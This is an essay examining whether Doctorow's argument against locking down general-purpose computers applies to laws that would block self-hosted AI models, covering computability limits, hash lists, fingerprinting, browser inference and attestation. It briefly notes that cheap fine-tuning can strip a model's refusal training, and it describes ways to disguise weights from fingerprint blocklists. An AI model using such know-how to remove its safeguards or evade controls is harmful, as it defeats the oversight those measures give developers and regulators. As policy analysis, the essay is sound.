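# The "war on general-purpose computing" argument and whether it applies to running AI models

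## What is the argument about the war on general-purpose computing?

A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough memory and time. Laptops, phones and data-centre servers are general-purpose computers, as are many of the computers inside cars and hearing aids. The "war on general-purpose computing" is the name that Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner, gives to attempts by governments and companies to stop these machines from running particular programs. He argues that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except a forbidden one. He says the nearest substitute is a computer that spies on its owner, and that a law requiring such computers will do widespread damage without stopping the forbidden program. Free-software advocates, who think people should be able to study and change the programs they run, were already making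 parts of this argument in the 1990s.

The dispute was originally about copied software, music and films. It matters for artificial intelligence because anyone can now download capable AI models and run them at home, and people who fear what those models can do have reason to want a way to stop them. Whether the old argument also applies to AI models depends on exactly what it claims, and its slogans are rather vague about that.

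### The wheel and the car

Doctorow set out the argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk he gave in Berlin in December 2011 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hackers' conference. He began by asking why competent legislators write such bad laws about computers. Parliaments have no member elected to represent biochemistry, he argued, yet they pass workable rules about it because legislators rely on rules of thumb. They ask whether a rule will work and how much else it will disturb.

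A regulator can usually remove one feature from a complicated, special-purpose thing, such as a car, and leave the rest intact. If a legislature is asked to ban hands-free phones in cars, people may dispute the evidence, but nobody will object that a car without a phone is no longer a car. The same approach doesn't work for wheels. If a legislature is asked to do something about wheels because bank robbers use them to get away, it will refuse, because nobody can make a wheel that is useful to everyone except robbers.

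Doctorow argues that a computer is a general-purpose tool like the wheel, though it looks more like the car. Because a computer is complicated, a spreadsheet or a game looks like one of its features, and "make me a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets" sounds like a modest request. In *The internet was made for privacy* (2025), published in his newsletter Pluralistic, he wrote that other general-purpose tools, such as wheels, are simple, while computers are both complex and universal. That combination misleads regulators. He added that there is no such thing as "Turing-complete minus one". A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time.

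Doctorow argues that games consoles and music players don't refute this, even though they run only what the maker allows, because they are still computers that can run every program. The maker adds software that hides some of what is running and prevents the owner from installing or stopping programs. In the talk, he called such an appliance "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". He defined it as a computer on which outsiders set policies without the user's knowledge, over the owner's objection. "Lockdown" (Doctorow, 2012), the article he adapted from the talk the next month, changes this to without the user's knowledge *or* over the owner's objection. The article's definition is better because it also covers a lock that the maker announces on the box.

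### Five problems, and then a treaty

Most of the talk's evidence comes from copyright. In the floppy-disk era, software companies tried to stop copying with deliberately damaged disks, plug-in hardware keys and questions that a buyer could answer only from a bulky printed manual. Honest customers hated these measures, and copiers patched the check out of the program. Once networks spread, one skilled person could patch a program and everyone else could download the patched copy.

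By the mid-1990s publishers hoped to sell films and songs by the day or by the play, which meant controlling a file after the customer had it. Doctorow described how each attempt at control required another. A seller can encrypt the file and supply a program that unlocks it only on certain terms, but must then stop the customer from saving the unlocked version and from finding the key inside the program. Some customers will manage it, so the seller also has to stop them from sharing the file, telling others how to extract keys, and publishing the keys.

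Technology could not do all this, so publishers turned to law. The World Intellectual Property Organization's Copyright Treaty of 1996 committed its members to anti-circumvention laws, which forbid removing or bypassing a technical lock, even on a device one owns. Doctorow also credits the treaty with the procedure for getting material taken off the internet after a complaint, but in the United States that procedure came from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Copying still kept getting easier. When such a rule fails, its supporters conclude that it did not go far enough, a process Doctorow compared to the nursery rhyme about the old lady who swallows a spider to catch a fly and then a bird to catch the spider.

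The talk's title refers to what he expected to happen next. He said that copyright was trivial to most politicians and would turn out to have been "a minor skirmish". He expected larger interests with stronger complaints to follow, because computers were becoming the working parts of everything else. His clearest example was radio. Regulators had always assumed that a radio's properties were fixed in the factory, but a software-defined radio can change from a baby monitor into an air-traffic transmitter when its owner loads a different program. The US Federal Communications Commission had already asked for comment on whether such radios should have to be housed in locked computers. He expected similar demands over self-driving cars, 3D printers and machines that assemble biological material. In *The coming war on general computation* (2011), his own posting of the talk, he wrote that this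 was alarming because all these products contain the same kind of computer, so anything that weakens it in one product weakens it in all of them.

He said that some programs would "even freak me out", and he could see why people who wanted limits would find an audience. But he argued that bans on particular instructions or messages would still be "wholly ineffective", and that every attempt to control PCs would end in hidden software working against the owner.

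That is a broad conclusion to draw from copyright, which is an unusual case because a very large public wanted the forbidden material, few people thought copying it was wrong, and one cracked copy could serve everyone. One of Doctorow's anecdotes also weakens his argument. He said the Motion Picture Association of America had circulated a memo supporting a US bill to block websites, arguing that the same methods worked in Syria, China and Uzbekistan. If the methods did work there, then blocking can succeed when a state is willing to go far enough, and the objection is to the measures the state must take.

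### Stallman and Zittrain

Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free-software movement, had described such a future fourteen years earlier in a short story, "The Right to Read" (Stallman 1997). In it, a student in 2047, Dan Halbert, is afraid to lend his computer to a classmate because every book on it reports to a central office who reads it and when. Another student is in prison merely for owning a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer watch a program run step by step. Ordinary users had begun to use debuggers to skip the copyright monitors, a judge ruled that this had become the tools' main use, and after that only licensed programmers could have them. Free operating systems were restricted too. In a note after the story, Stallman wrote that the Clinton administration or publishers had already proposed most of these measures, but that he had extrapolated the idea that the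 FBI and Microsoft would keep the master passwords to personal computers.

Five years later, Stallman criticized a real product plan. Microsoft, Intel and several media companies were promoting "trusted computing", in which each PC would contain a device holding cryptographic keys that its owner could not read. In *Can you trust your computer?*, Stallman (2002) renamed it "treacherous computing". Programs would use the device to control which other programs could run and which documents a person could open, and they would continually download new rules over the internet. A company could change the terms after a user had studied them, accepted them and come to depend on the program. Stallman expected people to break the copy protection at least some of the time, but said that this was "no excuse for the system". His objection, unlike much of Doctorow's, would still apply if the locks worked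 perfectly.

Stallman has since revised his forecast in postscripts to *Can You Trust Your Computer?*. In 2015 he wrote that the security chip then fitted to PCs had failed to enforce copy protection and was not dangerous, though the locks on phones, cars and televisions were as bad as he had feared. He withdrew that reassurance about PCs in 2022, because the newer chip could let a company verify remotely what software a machine was running, and some banking apps already rejected phones whose owners had installed a modified version of Android.

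Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, had a similar worry for different reasons. In an essay in *The Future of the Internet* (2008), he contrasted the Apple II of 1977, a blank slate whose uses Apple could hardly predict, with the first iPhone, which ran only what Apple put there. He thought users tired of viruses and crashes, rather than a conspiracy of film studios, would ask for locked machines, and that governments would then find those machines convenient.

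Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, describes two cases in which authorities ordered a company to change what customers' devices did, which was possible through connections built for innocent purposes. In August 2006, a Texas court found that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed a patent on digital video recorders. It ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. EchoStar could do this through the software updates that the boxes regularly collected from its servers. The order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote. He also reported that the FBI had secretly ordered a carmaker to turn an in-car assistance system into a listening device, which the public learned only because the company objected.

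Zittrain and Doctorow nearly contradict each other on whether locks work. Doctorow says they fail, while Zittrain feared that on devices like these they would work too well and make every mistaken judgment permanent. I think the most natural way to reconcile them is to consider what other machines are available. Zittrain agreed that enforcement misses a lot while ordinary PCs remain common, and wrote that it becomes close to perfect only if open alternatives are not widely available. He thought even a weak barrier had some effect on open machines, because it slows most people down and they do not look for a way around it. He also named material that would ideally be eliminated completely, including nuclear weapon designs.

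Critics thought Zittrain had exaggerated. A contributor to the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, called it a false choice, since locked gadgets and open computers can exist side by side. That is a fair answer to Zittrain's forecast about shoppers. It is much weaker against a legal requirement to block some program, because people could easily run the program on any open computers the government still allowed.

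### The argument in numbered steps

*The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (2012) includes Doctorow's summary of the talk, which is the closest he came to stating the argument formally. Without the repetition, the summary has four premises.

1. **Universality.** A general-purpose computer can run every program that fits it, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except a chosen one.
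2. **Locking and watching.** Blocking a program therefore takes a locked device, a computer on which someone other than the owner decides what may run, with software that watches for the forbidden program and that the owner cannot override.
3. **Failure.** The block does not stop the people it is meant to stop. Experts break the lock, and everyone else uses their method.
4. **Other uses.** The lock remains in place, and governments, companies and criminals turn it to purposes that nobody mentioned when it was introduced.

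The argument's conclusion is that lawmakers should not pass laws to suppress a program, even a bad one, by changing people's computers, because these laws take away people's control and security without providing the promised protection.

Universality is a claim about computation, and Doctorow called it "an iron law of nature" in a talk abstract, *Dead canary in the coalmine*. The second premise is about engineering. The last two are about how people and institutions behave, and historical evidence could show that they are true of some locks and false of others.

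The third and fourth premises are also in some tension, because a lock that anybody can break is a weak instrument of oppression. They are consistent if the lock stops most people most of the time but fails against a determined few. Doctorow probably means this, since he says that breaking such locks is not hard "for bad guys". But in that case the lock does have an effect, and whether that effect is worth having depends on the program being blocked.

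The fourth premise also concerns security. Software that can act on a computer without the owner's knowledge is useful to anyone who hijacks it, and governments that rely on such software have a motive to punish researchers who publish its flaws. Doctorow therefore likes security chips that show owners what is running and let them choose whom to trust, but objects to the same chips when the manufacturer makes the choice. The Software Freedom Law Center, a legal group for free-software developers, took up the argument within days. Williamson (2012), in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, tied it to the Center's campaign for disclosure of the software inside implanted medical devices.

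Doctorow allowed for one possible exception, in aircraft and nuclear reactors, where regulators will want the final say over the software. He conceded that this might do little harm elsewhere, because those industries already face unannounced inspections and heavy reporting duties. But he was uneasy about the precedent, and asked "how far will that creep?" once designers get used to devices that their users cannot override.

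The conclusion covers fewer rules than the rhetoric suggests. Premises 2 and 4 concern rules enforced inside the user's own machine. Police can use warrants and witnesses to enforce a law against having a certain program, so that law needs no lock on anyone's computer, and neither does a rule for chip factories. Doctorow predicted that plain bans would fail too, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

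### Weights, training and inference

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of weights and some code. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, often many billions of them, stored on disk as an ordinary file. The code, which is comparatively short, combines the weights with whatever the user types.

Training produces the model's weights, which start as more or less random numbers. The developer runs a passage of text through the model and measures how badly it predicts each next fragment. A procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text, usually on thousands of specialised chips, then run further rounds of training that shape how the model answers, including which requests it refuses.

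Inference is the use of trained weights to produce answers. The computer converts the question into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and calculates a score for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The weights don't change. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, and any general-purpose computer with enough memory can do the arithmetic, though it may be slow. In terms of the first premise, inference is a program like any other.

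Anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer may keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the strict sense. People usually modify a model by training it a little more, which costs far less than the original training and can undo the developer's choices about what the model should refuse. Zittrain observed that a musician who rerecords a song cannot recall the records already sold. Likewise, the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded.

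Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that the user owns or controls. When someone uses a model over the internet, the company that runs it can read their questions, block some of them and close their account. A self-hosted model requires no account, and the questions can stay on the user's machine. Doctorow checks his spelling with a local, open-source chatbot, and in Pluralistic in 2026 he defended this habit against readers who told him it would make him a worse writer.

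## Can a computer be built that runs every program except one?

Whether Doctorow's first premise is true depends on what "one program" means. If it means a particular file, engineers can easily build a computer that compares every file with the forbidden one and doesn't run it if they match. If it means any program that does a particular job, such as answering questions the way a certain AI model does, a theorem proved in 1953 rules out a perfect filter. Doctorow's phrase in *The coming war on general computation*, "some program that we don't like", could mean either. Lawmakers almost always want to stop the job, because anyone can get around a ban on one file by changing the file.

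### One machine that can imitate the others

The idea of a general-purpose computer goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *On computable numbers*, Turing (1936) imagined machines that read and write symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, each following its own fixed table of rules. He showed how to write any such table as a string of letters, and then as a single whole number, so that one machine could read another's rules. He then designed a universal machine, which produces the same output as any other machine whose description is on its tape.

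A universal machine can be very simple. David Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, describes one with only three instructions: add one to a number in memory, subtract one from it, and jump to another line of the program if the number is zero. To add two numbers, a program repeatedly subtracts one from the second and adds one to the first, until the second reaches zero. Multiplication is repeated addition, and longer sequences of the same three instructions can do everything else a modern chip does. Evans concludes that the processor in a microwave oven could imitate the world's most powerful supercomputer, given more time and enough memory.

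Doctorow's remark about "Turing-complete minus one" is partly right, because a chip designer can't block language models by leaving out an instruction. No instruction is specific to them. Inference is ordinary arithmetic, and a chip with no multiplication instruction can still multiply by adding. Even a computer that somehow couldn't give one exact set of answers could give the same answers with an extra full stop at the end. So a ban has to rely on a filter that inspects each program and allows or blocks it.

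### Why no filter is perfect

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a general limit on such filters. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, as opposed to how it is written.

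The usual proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Evans gives the modern version. Suppose a program called HALTS can always tell correctly whether any other program stops. Then someone can write a program called CONTRARY that runs HALTS on CONTRARY's own text, loops forever if HALTS predicts it will stop, and stops if HALTS predicts it will loop. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Turing had proved a closely related result about machines that go on printing digits forever.

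Now suppose a regulator has a perfect filter for a forbidden AI model. The filter, CHECK, reads any program and reports whether it behaves like the model, meaning that it gives the model's answer to every question. Anyone who had CHECK could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P, and ask whether P ever stops.
2. Write a new program Q, which runs P, throws away whatever P produces, and then answers the user's question by running the forbidden model.
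3. If P stops, Q reaches the model and behaves exactly like it. If P never stops, Q never answers anything.
4. Give Q to CHECK, without running it. "Yes" means that P stops, and "no" means that it doesn't.

Since no program can solve the halting problem, CHECK can't exist. Step 2 discards P's output because P itself might give the forbidden model's answers, which would make the test unreliable.

This proof doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had used similar reasoning about viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. He described a virus that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. He also showed that no procedure can always determine whether two versions of a program are equivalent. An inspector would need to determine roughly that to find out whether a file is the forbidden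 model in disguise.

Rice showed that the limit remains even if the filter only has to be right about programs that always finish, so a language model is not exempt just because it produces an answer of limited length and then stops.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program. It doesn't establish how often a filter must be wrong, or about which programs. Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular cases.

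It also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with finite memory can be in only finitely many states, so a program that runs long enough must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, an inspector could settle the halting problem for a real computer by simulating it for as many steps as it has states. Evans considers a tiny computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2 to the power of 131,072 possible states. That number is more than 39,000 digits long, so the method is useless in practice.

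The problem is still hard when a detector only has to find mutated copies of one known virus of limited length. Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist at the Athens University of Economics and Business, proved that doing this reliably is NP-complete, a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. The virus in his proof carries a logical formula and a counter, and each new copy tries the next combination of true and false values in the formula. To predict whether any descendant will find a combination that makes the formula true, the detector has to determine whether one exists.

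The same virus is easy to catch if the detector doesn't have to be exact. Spinellis pointed out that a detector could flag everything with the virus's general shape, whatever formula it carried. This takes time proportional to the file's length. The detector would wrongly flag a few harmless programs, but he thought users would probably accept this, because ordinary programs rarely have that shape.

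So a regulator can choose which mistakes to make. A filter that refuses every program it can't clear will never let the forbidden one through, and its only errors will be blocking programs that should be allowed. Compilers for many programming languages similarly reject any program they can't verify as free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly.

A cautious filter for AI models might refuse any program that spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, timed a small language model on an Apple laptop chip and found that this kind of multiplication took up about 93% of the time spent reading a prompt and 90% of the time spent writing the answer. The filter would catch nearly every language model, including permitted ones, along with a good deal of scientific and image-processing software.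 Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, but the owners of that software would have strong grounds to object to it.

Evans also mentions letting a suspicious program run while monitoring it and blocking certain actions. He sees no theoretical reason why this couldn't work perfectly, but it is hard to define the bad actions without also blocking good ones. This is hard even for a virus, whose bad action is definite, such as writing to another program's file. It would be harder for a chatbot, because its output is text and the monitoring software would have to judge what the text was for.

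### Listing the forbidden programs

Virus scanners mostly work from a list of known viruses. In a simple example from Cohen, a virus always has 1234567 as its first line, and the computer refuses to run any file that begins with that line. The attacker can get around this check by changing the line to 123456. Cohen concluded that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, but a virus can also be built to evade any particular detector.

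For a large file, the natural entry on the list is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single digit anywhere in a file produces a completely different one. A regulator could publish the hash of a forbidden weights file and require computers to refuse any file that matches.

People who run models at home often change these files for reasons unrelated to evasion. They usually round the weights to make the model fit in memory, a step called quantization. The software divides each weight by a scale factor, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it, then multiplies by the scale factor when it needs the weight. With a scale factor of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.15. With a scale factor of 0.01, it is stored as 14 and read back as 0.14. The model behaves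 much the same in both cases, but the two files have different hashes.

Levine and colleagues tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in four versions that ranged from 0.58 to 2.48 gigabytes. A regulator would need four hashes to cover those, and more for the other rounding methods in common use. Fine-tuned copies, which people have trained a little further, would need their own hashes too. In May 2026 the sharing site Hugging Face held 177,691 models in the file format of llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models at home. Even if a regulator listed every one, anyone could make an unlisted copy in seconds by altering one weight in its last decimal place. A list of hashes would therefore stop only people who download a listed file and don't change it. That may be a lot of people, but probably not the ones the regulator is most worried about.

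A better list would use fingerprints that also match modified copies of a model. Researchers have developed such fingerprints, mainly to catch companies that copy each other's models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one based on what happens inside a model when it refuses a request. Its tests covered 76 models derived from seven originals, and the fingerprints of original and copy were most similar after rounding, the change that defeats a hash most easily. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several methods. One gave a similarity score close to 1, the maximum, for every fine-tuned copy, while two others gave clearly lower scores for some copies.

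These results show that a forbidden list can do much better than exact matching. But the 76 modified models were among the most popular on Hugging Face, and their makers had no particular reason to disguise them. Someone who wants to hide a model can reorder its internal units, or scale up some weights and scale down others to compensate. According to *FNF* (2026), such changes defeat simple comparisons of the weights without affecting the model's answers. A more drastic option is to change the model's structure, because most existing fingerprints assume that the models being compared have the same structure. The makers of one public model, Solar 10.7B, built it from the weights of Mistral 7B and increased the number of layers from 32 to 48.

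False matches also occur. According to *FNF*, one established similarity measure gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models. A company investigating a suspected theft can have an expert check a false match, but no expert would be available to check one that causes a laptop to block a file.

Encryption makes the list harder to enforce. Spinellis describes viruses that encrypt their own code with a key that changes from copy to copy, and anyone can encrypt a weights file in the same way. The scanner then finds nothing recognisable on the disk, so it has to search the computer's memory while the program runs. That makes it the kind of monitoring software Doctorow predicts in his second premise.

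### Listing the permitted programs

A computer with a permitted list avoids all this by refusing everything that isn't on the list. It doesn't need to work out what a program does, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. It refuses the rounded, fine-tuned and encrypted copies because they are all unknown files.

In Pluralistic in October 2025, Doctorow claimed that nobody can make a computer that runs only the programs its manufacturer has authorised, and that the only option is to make modifying one a crime. As a statement about computation, this is wrong. A computer can easily check a file against a list, and games consoles do something similar whenever they start a game. Doctorow's claim is more plausible if he means that owners will find a way to remove the check, but that is a claim about engineering, and it depends on how the manufacturer enforces the list.

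A permitted list blocks much more than the forbidden program. The computer refuses a schoolchild's first program as well as a dangerous AI model, because neither is on the list. Spinellis mentions the same weakness in security software that compares programs with known good versions, which cannot judge software of unknown origin. Somebody has to approve each new program, and that person must decide whether it is forbidden, which no filter can always do. A human reviewer has some advantages over a filter, such as being able to ask for the source code, take a week over it, and say no when in doubt. But a computer that works like this runs only the few programs that somebody has approved, rather than every program except one.

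### The browser on the list

A computer that runs only the programs on a strict permitted list can still run the forbidden one. Some useful programs are interpreters, which run other programs. An interpreter, like a universal machine, takes the program it runs as part of its input. The computer checks that the interpreter is on the list, but the program the interpreter runs looks like data.

A web browser is an interpreter that nearly everyone has. Browsers run code written in JavaScript and in WebAssembly, a compact format that runs almost as fast as ordinary software. A newer feature, WebGPU, lets a web page run calculations on the computer's graphics chip. *WebLLM* (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used all three to run language models inside a browser, so a user only has to open a web address, without installing anything. On the same Apple laptop, a model with 8 billion weights ran in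 the browser at 71% of its speed as ordinary software, and a smaller one ran at 80%.

Users download a model's weights like any other file. *The Web-CLI*, a 2026 paper, describes a browser-based chat program that fetches from one gigabyte to eight or more and then sends nothing out. Somebody watching the network would see only a download about the size of a film.

Levine and colleagues ran their own browser software on 16 kinds of graphics chip, including those in iPhones. Apple decides which apps iPhone owners may install, but its own browser, Safari, is one of the approved apps, and a web page in Safari can run a language model that Apple has never reviewed. The model has to be small because Safari limited each tab to less than 500 megabytes of memory, and six of the ten models in the study came in files bigger than that.

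As the memory limit suggests, whoever controls the list can also restrict the interpreter. *GPU-Resident Speculative Decoding for In-Browser LLM Inference with WebGPU* (2026) explains that a browser already checks every command a page sends to the graphics chip. Those checks are for safety, so they allow a multiplication for a chatbot just as they allow one for a game. To tell the two apart, the browser would have to work out what the page was doing, which brings back the problem of the perfect filter.

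Removing WebGPU from browsers would not keep AI models out of them, because llama.cpp already ran in browsers without it, on the computer's main processor, through WebAssembly. If browser makers removed WebAssembly too, JavaScript could still express any program, and much of the web would stop working without JavaScript. Spreadsheets with macros and games with player-written add-ons also run programs that their users write. A list of permitted programs can be secure if it includes no interpreters, as in a hearing aid or a car's brakes, but few people would accept a laptop with that restriction.

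### Running and running fast enough

Each of those restrictions would, however, make the model slower. Universality guarantees that the computer can eventually produce an answer, but not that it will do so soon enough to be useful.

The differences can be large even when nobody is trying to obstruct anything. On one Apple chip, Levine and colleagues ran the same small model at about 52 tokens (fragments of text) per second in the Chrome browser and about one per second in Firefox. A 400-token answer, roughly 300 words, would take eight seconds in Chrome and nearly seven minutes in Firefox.

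Film studios and record companies could not have relied on slowing playback, because almost any computer is fast enough to play a song. An AI model needs far more calculation, so a rule that kept it off the graphics chip might make it too slow for conversation, even though it could still run. The rule would be much less effective against someone willing to leave the computer running overnight.

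## What does it take to make a computer refuse its owner?

A list of permitted programs works only if the owner can't switch off the check. Suppose the owner of a locked phone wants to run a home-made chatbot on it. The operating system won't open the app because nobody has approved it, so the owner edits the operating system to skip the check. The manufacturer can have an earlier program inspect the operating system before it starts, but then the owner can edit the earlier program. The first check has to be somewhere the owner can't edit, and on a modern phone it is in the chip.

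### From the chip to the app

The checks rely on digital signatures. Whoever approves software has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The approver uses the secret private key to compute a signature for one exact file, and any machine with the public key can confirm that the signature fits. If somebody changes one digit of the file, the signature no longer fits, and nobody can compute a new one without the private key. A phone needs only the public key, so an owner who takes the phone apart finds no secret for approving other software.

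According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone starts by running Boot ROM, a small program built into the processor at the factory that nobody can change afterwards. Boot ROM contains Apple's public key. If Apple kept the key in ordinary storage, an owner could replace it with a different one and approve any software.

When the owner turns the phone on, Boot ROM checks that Apple signed the next program, iBoot, before running it. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a signature isn't valid, the phone stops and enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings. Without these checks, the key in the chip would be useless, because the owner could load a kernel that ignored signatures.

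The kernel then checks every app, a step called code signing. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, developers must register and prove who they are before Apple issues the certificate they sign with. Outside the European Union, Apple also requires all iPhone apps to come from its App Store, after automated and human review. The system blocks unsigned code that an app tries to load later, since otherwise an approved app could download a forbidden program and run it. But an AI model's weights are data, not code, so code signing doesn't limit which weights an approved chat app can load. Apple would have to impose that limit during app review.

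Windows PCs stop checking much sooner. Their start-up check, Secure Boot, uses two lists in the firmware, the built-in software that runs first. The allowed list names the signers and files that may start the machine. The revoked list names those that are blocked, and it takes priority. The PC maker holds the master key, but Microsoft requires makers to include another key that lets Microsoft add entries to both lists. A person sitting at the machine can also change the settings through the firmware's menus. Secure Boot doesn't check ordinary applications, so a PC with it switched on can still run any AI model that fits in its memory.

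Google has chosen something in between for Android phones. On 30 September 2026 it began requiring developers of apps from participating stores to have verified identities, at first in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google will extend the rules worldwide in January 2027. Owners will still be able to install an unverified app, but only after several extra steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

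### Protecting a program while it runs

Signatures can't stop an owner from interfering with a program after it has started. A film player, for instance, has to keep the film's decryption key in memory while the film plays, so anyone who can read the memory can copy the key. To prevent this, the processor can set aside an area of memory and stop every other program, including the operating system, from reading or changing it.

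The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital-rights group, examined an early plan to put this feature in PCs along with "sealed storage". With sealed storage, the computer generates a file's key partly from the identity of the program asking for it and partly from the identity of the machine. A different program gets the wrong key, and so does the same program on another machine. In EFF's example, a virus might email a private diary to strangers, but they couldn't read it. A film studio could use sealed storage to stop the computer's owner from opening a film in a different player.

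No person holds the most important keys in this design, because they stay inside a security chip that does the calculations that need them. Microsoft (2003) conceded that a dedicated hacker with the hardware could conceivably extract them, but said this would affect only one machine. Physical attacks in 2025 weakened the protected areas of current server chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to an Ars Technica article that Pluralistic linked to.

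### Proving it to somebody else

Everything up to this point can happen inside one machine. Remote attestation adds a cryptographic report by which the machine proves to a distant party what software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. With a bank as the distant party, it can work like this:

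1. As the machine starts, each program takes a hash of the next one before running it, and stores the hash where later programs can't alter it.
2. The bank's server sends the machine a new random number.
3. A protected part of the machine signs the hashes and the random number with a private key.
4. The bank, or a service working for it, checks the signature, checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, and compares the hashes with a list of acceptable software.
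5. The bank decides whether to deal with the machine.

The random number stops the owner from sending a copy of an old report. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the owner must also be unable to extract the private key, because anyone who has it can forge reports. They warn that the reports reveal a great deal about a device and possibly about its users.

Without attestation, the bank has to trust whatever the machine sends. In 2003, as EFF pointed out, some banks required Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's.

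Attestation identifies software without determining whether it is dangerous, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it, just as the theorem doesn't prevent checking software against a list of permitted programs.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a use of attestation in which a manufacturer sells a device containing an encrypted AI model and releases the key only after the device proves that its software is unaltered. The customer can then use the model without being able to see its weights. This works because the manufacturer can withhold the key, but nobody can withhold an open-weight model from a person who has already downloaded it. A government that wanted to use attestation against such models would have to withhold something else, such as an internet connection. Companies already have a reason to do this on a small scale, and Birkholz and colleagues also describe office networks that admit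 only machines whose software meets a policy. I don't think the technology would prevent an internet provider from doing the same, though it would cause problems for every customer with an old or unusual computer.

### Updates the owner can't undo

When a manufacturer fixes a mistake in a lock, an owner who wants to break the lock has a good reason to go back to the old version. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains how the company prevents this. During an update, the device sends Apple's server a hash of each part of the new software, a random number and its chip's unique number. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs the hashes together with the chip number. The device checks this signature when it starts, so nobody can copy an old version from another device. Apple can stop anyone from installing a version by no longer signing it.

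Some manufacturers give the owner less choice about updating. In *The coming war on general computation*, Doctorow described Nintendo's 3DS games console, which updated itself whenever it could and made itself unusable if it detected changes to the old software. Attestation can have a similar effect without altering the machine, because a service can turn away anyone who hasn't installed the latest version.

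Revocation is looser on PCs. A PC accepts changes to its list of revoked software only if they carry a signature it recognises. Microsoft's original certificate for signing these changes dates from 2011 and has an expiry date of 24 June 2026, according to *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. PCs that missed the replacement still start and run normally, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), but they can't receive new revocations. A regulator who had a program added to the list would therefore not block it on those machines, and the list covers only start-up software on any PC.

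### Is a locked computer spyware?

Doctorow describes an appliance as a full computer with spyware added. He is right that it is a full computer, because none of these steps removes any ability from the processor. Apple's products are good evidence. Asahi Linux, a project that runs the Linux operating system on Macs, describes recent Macs in *Apple Silicon Platform Security* as essentially scaled-up iPhones and iPads. Apple lets Mac owners, but not iPhone owners, install a different operating system, and that difference is mostly a matter of policy.

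The word "spyware" is less accurate, because most people would take it to mean software that collects information about them, and a lock can work without doing that. When an iPhone checks a signature at start-up, it uses a key already in the chip. It doesn't need a connection, and it doesn't have to tell Apple that the owner tried to start something else. EFF opposed the plans for PCs, but it also wrote that nothing in them inherently required a mechanism for spying on users. Doctorow can reply that his definition is wider, since it covers any computer on which outsiders set policies over the owner's objection, including one with a lock that reports nothing.

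In practice, locked devices do send some information to their makers. An iPhone has to identify its chip and software to get an update. It also needs Apple's confirmation the first time someone opens an app that a company has written for its own staff. Code signing also requires developers to prove their identities before anyone can use their work.

When the maker of a lock doesn't control which programs a computer may run, it has to watch what the owner does. Doctorow's example was six million Sony audio CDs that secretly installed software on people's PCs. Sony couldn't decide what else those PCs ran, so the software watched for attempts to read the sound files and blocked them. It also hid itself from the owner.

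A government that banned one AI model but allowed every other program would be in Sony's position. People can encrypt the model, modify it or run it in a browser tab, so software that blocked it would have to inspect the computer's memory. To prosecute users, the government would also need the software to report what it found.

A strict list of permitted programs avoids this inspection as long as it includes no browser or other interpreter. So Doctorow's second premise is too strong for a games console, which can block programs without watching anybody, but it looks about right for a laptop in ordinary use.

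### The dispute over trusted computing

Engineers argued about most of this in 2002 and 2003, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies were planning to put sealed storage and attestation into ordinary PCs. This was the trusted computing plan that Stallman attacked. Another well-known critic, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that the plan would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it.

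Anderson agreed that owners could turn the system off. But then the security chip wouldn't release the keys to their protected files or their bank accounts, and he thought doing without these might be intolerable by 2008. He gave the example of a law firm that has received protected documents from a thousand clients. To change its word processor, the firm would need every client's permission.

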